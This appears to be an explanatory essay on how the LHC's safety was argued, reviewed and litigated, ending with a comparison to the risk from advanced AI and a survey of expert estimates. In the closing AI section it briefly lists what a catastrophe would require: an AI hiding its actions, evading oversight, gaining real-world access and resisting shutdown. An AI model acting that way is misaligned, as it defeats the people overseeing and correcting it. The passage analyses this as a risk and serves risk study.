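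Alexander applied this to an online debate in which people had used the cosmic-ray argument to put the risk from the LHC as low as one in 10²⁵. That figure might be right if cosmic rays and the LHC produced the same dangers, as the argument assumes, but the assumption fails for neutral black holes, which the Earth could trap only if they were slow. Alexander thought nobody should have been more than 99 per cent sure that such a simple argument was flawless. At that level of confidence, the argument can reduce the estimated risk by at most a factor of 100, for example from one in a million to one in 100 million.

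A participant in the discussion of *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* made this mistake. They were prepared to make a million statements as certain as "the LHC will not destroy the world" without expecting an error, because the Earth had survived so many cosmic rays. When someone pointed out the problem with neutral black holes, the participant admitted they hadn't known that a black hole could lose its charge. The conclusion was still right, as the evidence from white dwarfs shows, but the participant's confidence had come from a flawed argument.

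Whether a collider is more like the election or the lottery depends on what people should believe without the safety argument. One of Alexander's readers argued that it is like the lottery, because the only theories in which the LHC makes black holes are speculative and also predict that the black holes evaporate. Anyone who thinks these theories are nonsense has lost the reason to expect black holes, so doubt about the physics should *lower* the estimated risk. This is a good answer to someone who doubts the theories as a whole, but a less good one to someone who thinks they are right that black holes form and wrong that they evaporate. It also doesn't apply to strangelets.

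The post *Advancing Certainty* raises the more basic objection that doubt about a model needs reasons, just as the model does, and that "science has been wrong before" is a poor one. Physicists now know why Lord Kelvin got the age of the Earth wrong and can avoid his mistake, so his failure is weaker evidence against them than it was against his contemporaries. The post also criticizes a popular test of confidence, which is to ask whether you could make a million equally certain statements and be wrong only about once. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had applied this test to the LHC. The post suggests that people say no partly because they picture themselves getting tired, and that they should instead imagine a computer working through the evidence.

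Alexander replied that modern physicists belong in the same group as earlier scientists, perhaps including Kelvin, who also knew their predecessors' mistakes and meant to avoid them. One could test this by checking whether the best physicists of 1950 had a better record of predictions by 2000 than those of 1850 had by 1900. Alexander had also just got two out of ten quiz questions wrong after being 96 per cent sure of each.

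*Advancing Certainty* is right that a vague unease about science shouldn't override a calculation. But the rates at which today's scientists withdraw papers and make errors are the sort of specific evidence that the post requires. They justify doubting that an argument's chance of being unsound is as low as one in a billion, though they don't settle what to believe if the argument is unsound.

### The pencil objection

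One objection to the reasoning of Ord and colleagues is that it might forbid even dropping a pencil, because if a careful safety argument can't rule out a disaster, it seems that nothing can. They replied that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the expected losses from the two choices cancel out.

Another reader of Schneier's blog answered with a parody, which supposed that a pencil is the most stable form of matter and that dropping one fast enough would turn the universe into pencil. Physicists would object, but the parody gave a one-in-10,000 chance that their objections are wrong and, if they are, perhaps a one-in-ten chance that "pencilets" are real, which makes the risk one in 100,000. The reader concluded that we should expect millions of deaths. The correct figure for six billion people is 60,000, which is still an absurd estimate for dropping a pencil.

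The absurdity comes from the one-in-ten figure. There is no reason to believe in pencilets even if the case against them is faulty, and anyone could invent a thousand rival objects that turn the universe into spoons or teapots. They can't all have a one-in-ten chance of being real. Strangelets deserve more attention because physicists proposed strange matter for reasons unrelated to fears about colliders, and could describe how a strangelet would grow. P(X|¬A) should therefore be far higher for strangelets than for pencilets, but the comparison doesn't show whether it is above one in 50,000 for strangelets.

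It is less clear whether leaving a collider off is equally suspect. In *Better safe than sorry*, the computer scientist Aaronson jokingly demanded that CERN switch on the LHC at once. He imagined that aliens might visit next year and enslave any species too primitive to have found the Higgs boson, or that a lump of antimatter might be heading for the Earth that we could deflect only with knowledge from the LHC. His serious point was that critics assumed, without evidence, that running the machine was more likely to end the world than leaving it off.

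The economist Robin Hanson objected that this assumption was surely right for *immediate* destruction, and Aaronson agreed. But Aaronson had no idea which choice made the destruction of civilization by 2100 more likely, because unforeseen chains of events would matter more than strangelets. For example, the LHC might draw physicists away from other posts, and some of the vacancies might go to brilliant Iranians who would otherwise have worked on their country's nuclear programme. He did not expect these effects to cancel exactly. Scientific knowledge had usually done good, and he thought this small advantage outweighed the risk from strangelets.

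The reply about pencils therefore doesn't apply to the disasters people feared from the collider, since leaving the machine off carries no matching danger. Aaronson's long-run argument may well be correct, but it is a claim about the collider's benefits.

### What a fallible review can establish

Most people can't check the physics, so their main evidence is that reviewers approved the machine. Bayes' rule gives the most that this approval can be worth:

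odds of danger after approval = odds before × P(approval | dangerous) / P(approval | safe)

Suppose the reviewers would pass a dangerous machine one time in a thousand and would always pass a safe one. Their approval then divides the odds of danger by 1,000. Someone who put the chance of danger at one in a million before the review should put it at about one in a billion afterwards, even if the report gives a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reviewers would also reject half of all safe machines, their approval divides the odds by only 500, because safe machines would pass less often. If they would approve any machine, their approval doesn't change the odds.

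This makes strict limits on risk hard to meet through review alone. Keeping expected deaths below ten among 6.5 billion people requires a risk below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. If reviewers miss one danger in a thousand, a person has to put the risk below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ before reading their verdict. Meeting Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year would require a starting estimate of 10⁻¹² a year.

Better checking can make reviewers more reliable, up to a point. A participant in *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* cited research suggesting that people rarely get their error rate below 0.5 per cent per statement without repeated checks, and that a check typically finds about 80 per cent of the errors. If every round caught 80 per cent of the remaining errors, three rounds would lower the rate to one in 25,000, and ten rounds to less than one in a billion. In practice each round probably catches a smaller share than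 the one before, because the easy errors are caught first. Extra rounds also won't reveal a false belief that all the checkers share.

This limit applies to what the reviewers' approval can establish by itself. A good report can also give readers facts they didn't know, such as the ages of nearby white dwarfs, which astronomers measured for other reasons. A reader who understands why those ages matter can lower their estimate of the risk further than the approval alone would justify, though they may also have misunderstood something.

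A low starting probability of disaster needs its own support. One participant in the same discussion noted that no prediction of the Earth's destruction has ever come true, but this is weak support because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Physics offers better support, since a disaster would require several surprises. But reviewers also rely on the need for those surprises when they approve the machine, so anyone who uses it to set a low starting probability and then treats the approval as entirely new evidence counts part of the evidence twice.

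### Independent and correlated layers

Extra arguments lower the risk less the more often they fail together. The figures in this table are invented. Both columns have three arguments, and the first argument has the same chance of failing in each.

| | Independent arguments | Correlated arguments |
|---|---|---|
| First argument fails | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Second fails, if the first has | 10⁻² | 0.5 |
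| Third fails, if the others have | 10⁻² | 0.5 |
| Disaster, if all three have failed | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Total risk | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected deaths among 6.5 billion people | 0.65 | about 1,600 |

Correlation between the arguments' failures makes the estimated risk 2,500 times higher and takes it past the limit of 1,000 expected deaths that Ord and colleagues used as an illustration. The first argument alone would give a risk of 10⁻⁶, so adding two arguments that tend to fail when it does lowers the estimate only by a factor of four.

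A reviewer who examined the arguments one at a time might miss the difference between the columns, because the second argument alone could have a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in both. The columns differ in how likely the second argument is to fail *if the first has failed*. To find that out, the reviewer has to look for assumptions that the arguments share.

Even a small chance of a shared mistake can account for most of the chance that every argument fails. If the three independent arguments also have a one-in-a-million chance of resting on a single false assumption that defeats them all, the chance that all three fail rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Testing that assumption would reduce this figure much more than adding a fourth argument that relied on it, which would barely help however strong it was otherwise.

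### How independent the black-hole arguments are

The official safety case on black holes relies first on their decay, then on their charge, and finally on the survival of old stars. The arguments from decay and charge are closely connected, which strengthens the case here because whatever stopped a black hole from decaying would probably also stop it from losing its charge.

The arguments from decay and from stars are correlated in a less helpful way, because they can fail together. Plaga's scenario is implausible, but in it a single departure from Hawking's theory defeats both.

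The arguments from charge and from stars both assume that cosmic rays have made enough of these black holes. Giddings and Mangano allowed for one possible error in this assumption by treating the rays as all heavy nuclei. Their further evidence from neutron stars would fail only if the rays were mostly very heavy and the expected high-energy neutrinos were also either missing or interacting with matter in an unusual way. But the same two physicists calculated how black holes would grow in the Earth, white dwarfs and neutron stars, so one misconception could affect all three calculations. Sokolov and Pshirkov later checked the work, which provides some protection against this.

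The black-hole case is therefore probably much closer to the table's independent column than to its correlated one. If the third argument's chance of failing were one in ten instead of one in a hundred, to allow for scenarios like Plaga's, the total risk in the independent column would rise to 10⁻⁹, or 6.5 expected deaths.

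## Who judged the risk: reviewers and courts

Reviewers, like arguments, can all fail for the same reason if they share training, loyalties or a blind spot. So for anyone who has to take the physics on trust, it matters who the reviewers were, what they stood to lose, and whether anyone outside particle physics could overrule them.

### The reviewers

CERN's 2003 review had six authors, all but one from outside the laboratory, according to Cartlidge (2010) in *Law and the end of the world*. The 2008 review had five authors, and four of them, John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, worked in CERN's theory division. Ellis and colleagues give the same address for the fifth, Igor Tkachev, but list his permanent address as the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. None of the five belonged to the teams running the LHC's experiments.

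Mangano also co-wrote the paper on stable black holes that supports the 2008 report, with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Johnson points out that CERN had already approved Giddings for a visiting position while he was working on the paper.

The 2003 panel had more outsiders than the later one but produced the weaker safety case. It relied on evaporation to dismiss the danger from black holes. A CERN physicist and a physicist who would later visit CERN worked out what would happen if the black holes didn't evaporate. The comparison isn't fair, because the later reviewers had five more years of research to draw on. Still, having no stake in a machine doesn't make a reviewer better at finding the gap in an argument.

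The president of CERN's Council then asked the Scientific Policy Committee, a group of scientists from outside CERN, for a second opinion. The committee set up a panel of five: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Bryan Webber, Fabio Zwirner and the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The panel examined the 2008 report and the paper by Giddings and Mangano, and the full committee endorsed the panel's findings.

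In its four-page *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the CERN Scientific Policy Committee examined the comparison with cosmic rays and then each feared object, and agreed with the reviewers every time. It thought the evidence from white dwarfs turned a very strong case on black holes into a "much stronger safety proof". It also noted that the white dwarf argument would need further work before it could cover much more powerful colliders, and that the neutron star argument depended on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that astronomers had yet to confirm.

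The panel made a stronger claim about vacuum collapse, ruling out a catastrophe at the LHC "or any future accelerator". That goes too far, since cosmic rays are evidence of a machine's safety only if they have already created the same conditions.

The panel's five well-qualified members provided a useful check on the physics, but they reported no calculations of their own. They gave no probability of disaster, no estimate of the chance that the argument was wrong, and no view on how much risk would be acceptable. Their review left open the questions Kent had been asking since 2000.

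Johnson noticed that the wording grew more confident as the conclusion moved up through the organization. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which allows for a small risk. The 2008 report found "no conceivable danger", and the committee called the result a proof, although nobody had produced new evidence since the first statement.

### What the reviewers had at stake

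Johnson's best-known complaint compares CERN to a drug company trying to sell a medicine on the word of five employees, who relied on the work of one of the five and a scientist about to join the company as a visitor. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* quotes him as saying that if a drug company did this, "it would be a scandal of epic proportions".

The comparison is unfair because it counts Tkachev as an employee and leaves out the outside panel. Drug companies also run many of their own safety trials, but they can't sell a drug until a regulator with no interest in the sale has approved it. The LHC had no such regulator. The Council that accepted the safety report represented the governments that had paid for the machine.

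Finding reviewers with no connection to the project would have been hard. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there to do research. Johnson describes the other half as their friends and acquaintances, and cites the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who found the particle physics community small, closed and dependent on personal relationships. Even a reviewer from another laboratory, with no salary at stake, might have to face colleagues who had waited twenty years for the data.

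The review's timing added to the pressure. Kent told Cartlidge that independent experts should assess an experiment before construction begins, rather than a panel that a laboratory sets up once newspapers take an interest. A finding of danger in the early 1990s would have wasted only some design work, but by the summer of 2008 the LHC had cost about €6 billion, and the same finding would have wasted most of that money.

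Other critics were more worried about candour. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero complained in 2000, during the dispute over RHIC, that many physicists he had corresponded with seemed to care more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively. Johnson found some support for this at CERN. Its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small.

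In August 2008 Ellis gave a talk to colleagues at CERN on the LHC's safety. Someone in the audience remarked that he had "very wisely" avoided the word "probability", because any chance, however small, looks bad when critics multiply it by the harm of the world ending. Ellis agreed. He also said he had contacted the astronomer Martin Rees, whose name had become attached to a risk estimate of one in 50 million. Rees told him he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk. Ellis was keeping the statement in case the subject came up again.

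The physicists had some reason to be wary of giving a number. Richard Posner had mistaken an upper bound for an estimate, and a headline writer could easily do the same. But without a number, nobody can compare the risk with a limit, and the public never gets to discuss what the limit should be. Engelen's instruction also went beyond the observational evidence, which could only set an upper bound on the probability.

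Ellis didn't always take this position. Dacey (2010), in *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*, reports asking him at a conference that February whether physicists should tell journalists there was no chance of a disaster. "I'm a scientist," Ellis replied. "We deal in probabilities."

### "A foregone conclusion"

Three weeks earlier, Ellis had called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", the remark of his that critics quote most often. Cartlidge was writing about Johnson's legal work and had asked Ellis for a response. Ellis said that the answer to every new speculation came back to cosmic rays. Cartlidge then asked whether the reviews were therefore nothing more than a curiosity, and Ellis made the remark in his reply.

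In that context, it is a claim about the strength of the evidence. An astronomer asked to review whether the Sun will rise tomorrow could also honestly regard the result as foregone. Ellis told the conference that colleagues had given up months of research to work out how the black holes would behave, which suggests they did not treat the work as a formality.

The remark is still a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the reviewers' word. Approval is evidence of safety only if the reviewers would probably have withheld it from a dangerous machine. A reviewer who is certain of the answer before starting has less reason to look for an assumption that everyone has missed. This kind of certainty produced the mistaken assurance about black holes in 1999. Readers who take Ellis at his word should give little weight to the verdict and judge the report by its arguments.

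Those arguments are better than his summary of them. The case of neutral black holes was not settled before Giddings and Mangano began their work, because they could not have known that they would find suitable white dwarfs.

### The defence

CERN's head of communications, James Gillies, answered Johnson by listing the checks. The Council, with delegates from what were then 20 member states, has to endorse everything the laboratory does. The Scientific Policy Committee is external, and a journal peer-reviewed the 2008 report. The executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division and a committee of German particle physicists also endorsed the report's conclusions.

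Only specialists can check the physics, as CERN's defenders also argue, but those specialists don't have to work for the laboratory. Kent, whose criticism led the RHIC committee to correct its report, is a quantum theorist at Cambridge, and Plaga is an astrophysicist. Eight years after Giddings and Mangano published the number of black holes that the Earth would trap, Sokolov and Pshirkov found the mistake in it. They could all check the physics because the laboratories had published their reasoning in full, and that openness did more to make the safety case trustworthy than the choice of reviewers did.

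Physicists also considered weaker arguments from critics. Otto Rössler, a German biochemist who believed that black holes from the LHC could grow exponentially, met the CERN physicist Rolf Landua in July 2008. Landua passed Rössler's paper to Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, who listed its errors and concluded that no serious journal would accept it. Ten days after CERN released the safety report, the German parliament's research service produced its own paper on the black hole question, *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008).

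Openness works only if critics have time to check the arguments, though, and CERN gave them very little. The report and the black hole paper both came out on 20 June 2008, less than twelve weeks before the first beam. Critics got another fourteen months before the first collisions only because the magnets failed.

### What the courts decided

Opponents of RHIC and the LHC went to court in at least four countries. The table shows what each court decided and how far it considered the physics.

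| Court | Date | Outcome and ground | Did the judges assess the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts in California and New York (RHIC) | Suits filed in 1999 and 2000 | California had no jurisdiction over a New York laboratory; New York dismissed the second suit because the first was still active | No |
| Swiss court | By February 2010 | Treaties give CERN immunity | No |
| European Court of Human Rights | August 2008 | Refused to stop the start-up, without giving reasons | Unknown |
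| US district court, Hawaii | 26 September 2008 | No jurisdiction | No |
| German Constitutional Court | 18 February 2010 | Complaint inadmissible, because it did not show a plausible danger | Only whether the warning was coherent |
| US appeals court, Ninth Circuit | 24 August 2010 | No standing to sue | Only to call the fear speculative |
| Higher administrative court, Münster | October 2012 | Appeal rejected | Yes, by accepting CERN's reports |

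Walter Wagner, who had brought both suits against RHIC, filed the Hawaii case with Luis Sancho on 21 March 2008. They sued CERN and three American bodies that had helped with the LHC: the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the laboratory Fermilab. They warned of strangelets, black holes and magnetic monopoles, and asked the court to stop the machine.

Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) because the American role in the LHC was too small to give her authority over the case. The only law she found that might have given her authority was the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" beforehand. She explained that whether an action counts as federal depends on how much of the money and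 control is American. The United States had paid $531 million of the LHC's $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 per cent, and earlier courts had found that 10 per cent was too little. It had helped to build 38 of about 1,890 magnets and had no vote in CERN's Council.

The size of the feared disaster played no part in this test, so a 9 per cent share in a machine that might destroy the Earth counted the same as one in a bridge. Gillmor read a brief from the physicists Sheldon Glashow, Richard Wilson and Frank Wilczek of the RHIC committee, after they proved that it was really theirs. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in the political process. American politicians could have withheld money, but by her own findings they had no say in whether the LHC ran, and she ruled sixteen days after the first beam.

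Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. A plaintiff has to show a credible threat of harm, a link between the harm and the defendant's conduct, and a good chance that a ruling would help. Wagner failed on all three because his fear was speculative, the US government didn't control the collider, and CERN was not a party, since nobody had properly served it with the court papers.

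The last two reasons are hard to fault. The first is a problem for anyone suing to prevent an unprecedented disaster, because they must show that the threat is credible before the court will hear evidence about how credible it is.

A group of mostly German and Austrian critics applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 26 August 2008. Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights* describes them as physicists, professors and students. They argued that the LHC endangered the citizens of all 27 countries then in the European Union. Within days the court refused to block the start-up, but Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* and the critics' spokesman, in Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, both noted that it still had to consider whether the experiment violated the right to life. The application was still pending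 in early October, according to a lawyer commenting on the blog Conflict of Laws (2008), and Cartlidge found in February 2010 that no court anywhere had ruled on the merits of the case against the LHC.

### The German standard

The most thoughtful ruling came from Germany. The complainant was a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. She got around CERN's immunity by suing her own government, which has a vote in the CERN Council. She wanted it to press for limiting the collision energy to a level that older accelerators had already shown to be safe. A court in Cologne turned her down two days before the first beam, and a higher court rejected her appeals that winter. She then went to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the state had to protect her life until someone had disproved the warnings empirically. She believed that, in the worst case, the planet had less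 than five years left.

The order of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) sets a demanding standard for the state. The worse the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Current science must practically rule out a disaster of apocalyptic size. If there is a comprehensible way for one to happen, and experts either discuss it or can't fully exclude it, the state must take precautions and stop any activity of its own that creates the danger. The judges gave no number, but this standard is closer to an acceptance threshold than anything CERN published.

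The judges then placed a heavy burden on the person raising the alarm. They reasoned that some doubt always remains at the edge of knowledge, and that citizens have to live with it, or large experiments would be impossible. To show a risk beyond that doubt, a complainant has to address the attempts to refute her warning and argue at an adequate technical level. She can't rely on general distrust of physical laws, or on a chain of events that nobody could test independently. Parts of this complainant's case depended on ideas she called an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The press report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) translated the verdict as saying that she had failed to offer "a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

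The judges refused to relax this burden just because the feared harm was so great. If they had, anyone could stop any research by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Their approach is a legal answer to the problem of the "pencilets", because it requires a danger to be somewhat credible before its size counts. It also deals with a weakness in her case, which treated the lack of a disproof as evidence.

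Ord and colleagues argue that the experts might have made a mistake nobody had spotted, but a court applying this standard would probably dismiss that as general distrust of physics. Plaga's scenario would have had a better chance, because it sets out a mechanism and responds to the published safety case.

The court also declined to say which physicists were right. It held that weighing scientific opinions is the government's job, and that judges can check only whether the government has done it properly. The lower courts had found no sign that officials had ignored a relevant scenario. The court left open whether Germany has any duty to protect its citizens from an international organization to which it belongs.

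The ordinary courts then took up the main case. OpEdNews, in an account sympathetic to the critics, describes a three-hour hearing in Cologne early in 2011 at which Rössler debated two scientists representing CERN. It presents the outcome as a call for the government to hold a conference on the risks, but the presiding judge, as quoted, suggested only that such a conference should be possible.

In October 2012 the higher administrative court in Münster rejected a German woman's appeal, as AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) reported. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes the state's justice ministry as saying that, given CERN's reports of 2003 and 2008, a hazard was impossible according to the state of science. No other court came as close to ruling on the physics, but this one relied on the reports whose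 reliability the critics disputed, so its agreement adds little independent evidence. The American government had similarly relied on the 2008 report, attaching it to its defence in Hawaii.

### Johnson's tests for judges

Johnson thinks judges could do better without learning the physics. They already have the power to stop dangerous activities. In 1946 an American appeals court ruled against a coal mine whose tunnels threatened a railway line, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Judges have also weighed scientific risks before. In 1997 the federal court in Hawaii considered estimates of the probability and cost of an accident before refusing to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium.

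A court's usual methods fail for a threat to the whole planet. The court would normally call expert witnesses, but Johnson writes that these experts "are either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives". Cost-benefit analysis also fails, because even the smallest risk is too much if the Earth is infinitely valuable, while a quick end to the world counts as no loss if the court follows the American rule that the dead can't collect damages for their own deaths.

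He therefore proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their assurance. His 2009 article suggests the first four of these questions, and his 2017 chapter adds the other two:

1. Is the theory behind the assurance well established, or do scientists still dispute it?
2. Could the assessors have made a mistake in their model, calculations or observations?
3. Does the group's culture discourage doubt?
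4. Did the people who assessed the risk have a stake in the result?
5. Is the argument so complicated that it leaves a lot of room for judgement?
6. Are the same experts equally confident about risks outside their own field?

Johnson thinks the LHC does badly on most of these questions. The official rationale had changed, and the black hole paper was long and full of choices about what to assume. His example for the second question comes from CERN's own tunnel, where one of the magnet units that Fermilab had supplied burst during a test in 2007. Fermilab's director was "dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews had failed to catch the mistake. Those reviews covered ordinary hardware, so the mistake isn't evidence about black holes, but it shows that capable people can miss a basic error even after checking four times.

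His example for the last question is the physicist Lisa Randall, who called the risk of dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent". Writing about the financial crisis, Randall had warned that experts can be short-sighted and have conflicts of interest, and that unlikely events deserve attention when the damage would be large. She admitted she didn't quite know how to reconcile this with her trust in physicists. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because particles have been colliding in nature for billions of years and there is no such natural record for derivatives trading.

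Ellis scornfully compared the 2009 article to the prosecution's speech in a television courtroom drama. He pointed out that Johnson was wrong to say the LHC would create particles unseen since the Big Bang, because cosmic rays make them all the time. His main objection was that a court has to get at the truth, so it can't avoid asking whether the science is right. Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, didn't want a project's fate to depend on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact". He feared that the American legal system, in which each side argues its own case, would give bad science more weight than it deserves.

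Another problem is that the tests would flag almost every large experiment. Careers always depend on these experiments, and they always involve unsettled theory, because settled theory doesn't need an experiment. If every dangerous project showed these warning signs, and so did nine in ten safe ones, finding the signs would raise the odds of danger by only a ninth.

The question about complexity can even mislead a judge. Johnson is right that a simple argument leaves less room for bias. But the simplest argument for the LHC's safety, that the Earth has survived cosmic rays, has a gap, and the long calculation about white dwarfs closed it. A judge who marked down complicated arguments would have preferred the weaker case.

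The tests are more useful for deciding what to ask for next. A judge who finds that nearly all the reviewers work for the laboratory has learned very little about black holes, but has good reason to order a review by outsiders. That would delay the collider by a few months, far less than a ban would, and the judge could order it without deciding who is right about Hawking radiation.

Johnson has said that he has no wish to shut down the LHC and thinks a disaster unlikely. He hopes courts will use his approach for other technologies too, including genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. To apply it to CERN, a court would first need authority over the laboratory. CERN's treaties protect it from lawsuits in its two host countries, and the American courts found that the US government had no control over the machine. That left the member states, which could have delayed the start-up by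 a vote in the Council.

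## How the risk from AI differs from the collider's

In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk of a catastrophe from particle accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. Twenty years later, Tegmark put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90 per cent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The second figure is nearly a trillion times the first. Few AI researchers would put the chance as high as 90 per cent, but many put it at several per cent or more, a risk that no physicist who reviewed the colliders would have accepted.

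### No natural record and no tested theory

According to CERN, nature had already done whatever the LHC would do many times over, and this was the simplest evidence that the collider was safe. Advanced AI has no comparable natural record stretching back billions of years, so nobody can count safe trials and derive an upper limit on the risk.

AI developers do have a short record. If they have released 100 models without a catastrophe, then by the rule that applied to the kettles, the risk from one more model *of the same kind* is probably below 3 per cent. But developers build each new model to do things that earlier ones couldn't, so the old record is weak evidence about the new model's risk. The cosmic-ray argument has the same limitation.

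The collider's reviewers could also use theories that physicists had tested for decades. AI researchers have no equivalent. AI companies are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one, but Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

A sceptic can fairly point out that an AI disaster, like a strangelet disaster, requires several unlikely things to happen together. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists some of them: an AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. But whether strange matter is stable is a fact of nature that no work at Brookhaven could change, whereas developers are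 deliberately improving AI systems' ability to plan, and giving them more access, because customers want both.

Jason Matheny, then director of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compared emerging technologies with the first atomic bomb test. He said scientists had exploded the bomb before they worked out why it couldn't ignite the atmosphere, and that people should assess the risks of AI in uses such as missile warning beforehand. His history is slightly wrong, because Bethe had done a calculation in 1942. His advice is also harder to follow for AI, because Bethe could calculate how much energy burning nitrogen would gain and lose, but nobody knows which quantities to calculate for an AI system.

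### One machine or many developers

CERN could have removed the whole risk from the LHC by leaving it off, and no rival laboratory was about to switch on a similar machine. An AI company that stops removes only its own share of the risk. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops, that chance falls to about 8.6 per cent, but it may not fall at all if the other nine then hurry to win its customers.

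With many developers, the most optimistic one also in effect decides for everyone, so all of them have to judge the danger correctly. Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, and each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent.

People inside the industry describe the problem in similar terms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. By September, executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race by themselves, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *AI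 researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development at the frontier. In 2008, by contrast, professional bodies of particle physicists endorsed the LHC's safety report.

It isn't clear how many developers there will be. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 46 per cent expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, and 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. An agreement to wait would be much easier to reach among a few actors.

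### What experts think the chances are

Most of the published upper bounds on the risk from RHIC were about 10⁻⁵ or lower. The figures for AI are easy to misread because they are estimates, not upper bounds, and refer to different disasters.

| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
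| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Panel drawn from 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| 22 forecasters and specialists | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% in the worried group, 0.12% in the sceptical group |

The first row comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the organizers worded the question about extinction in several ways. The version behind these results, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it in "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation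 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 per cent in the same survey put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

The newest forecasts are from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026. The estimates varied greatly with the definition of a disaster. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave a 1 per cent chance if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid, which the survey defines as AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

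*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the much higher figure in the third row partly because it defines catastrophe broadly. More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms would each count. The paper notes that forecasting tournaments which asked about 800 million deaths produced figures of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. It also describes its own numbers as a summary of expert beliefs, which nobody has checked against real frequencies.

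Individual estimates of the chance of doom vary even more. Those Scribner collects range from 99.99 per cent, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", given by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2026 a researcher at the same company put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gave 10 to 20 per cent in August but added that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

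### The case for lower figures

The sceptics in the last row of the table were mostly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they and the worried specialists worked together on their disagreement. The worried group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. A good record on elections and wars is some reason to listen to the sceptics, though it may not carry over to a technology with no precedent.

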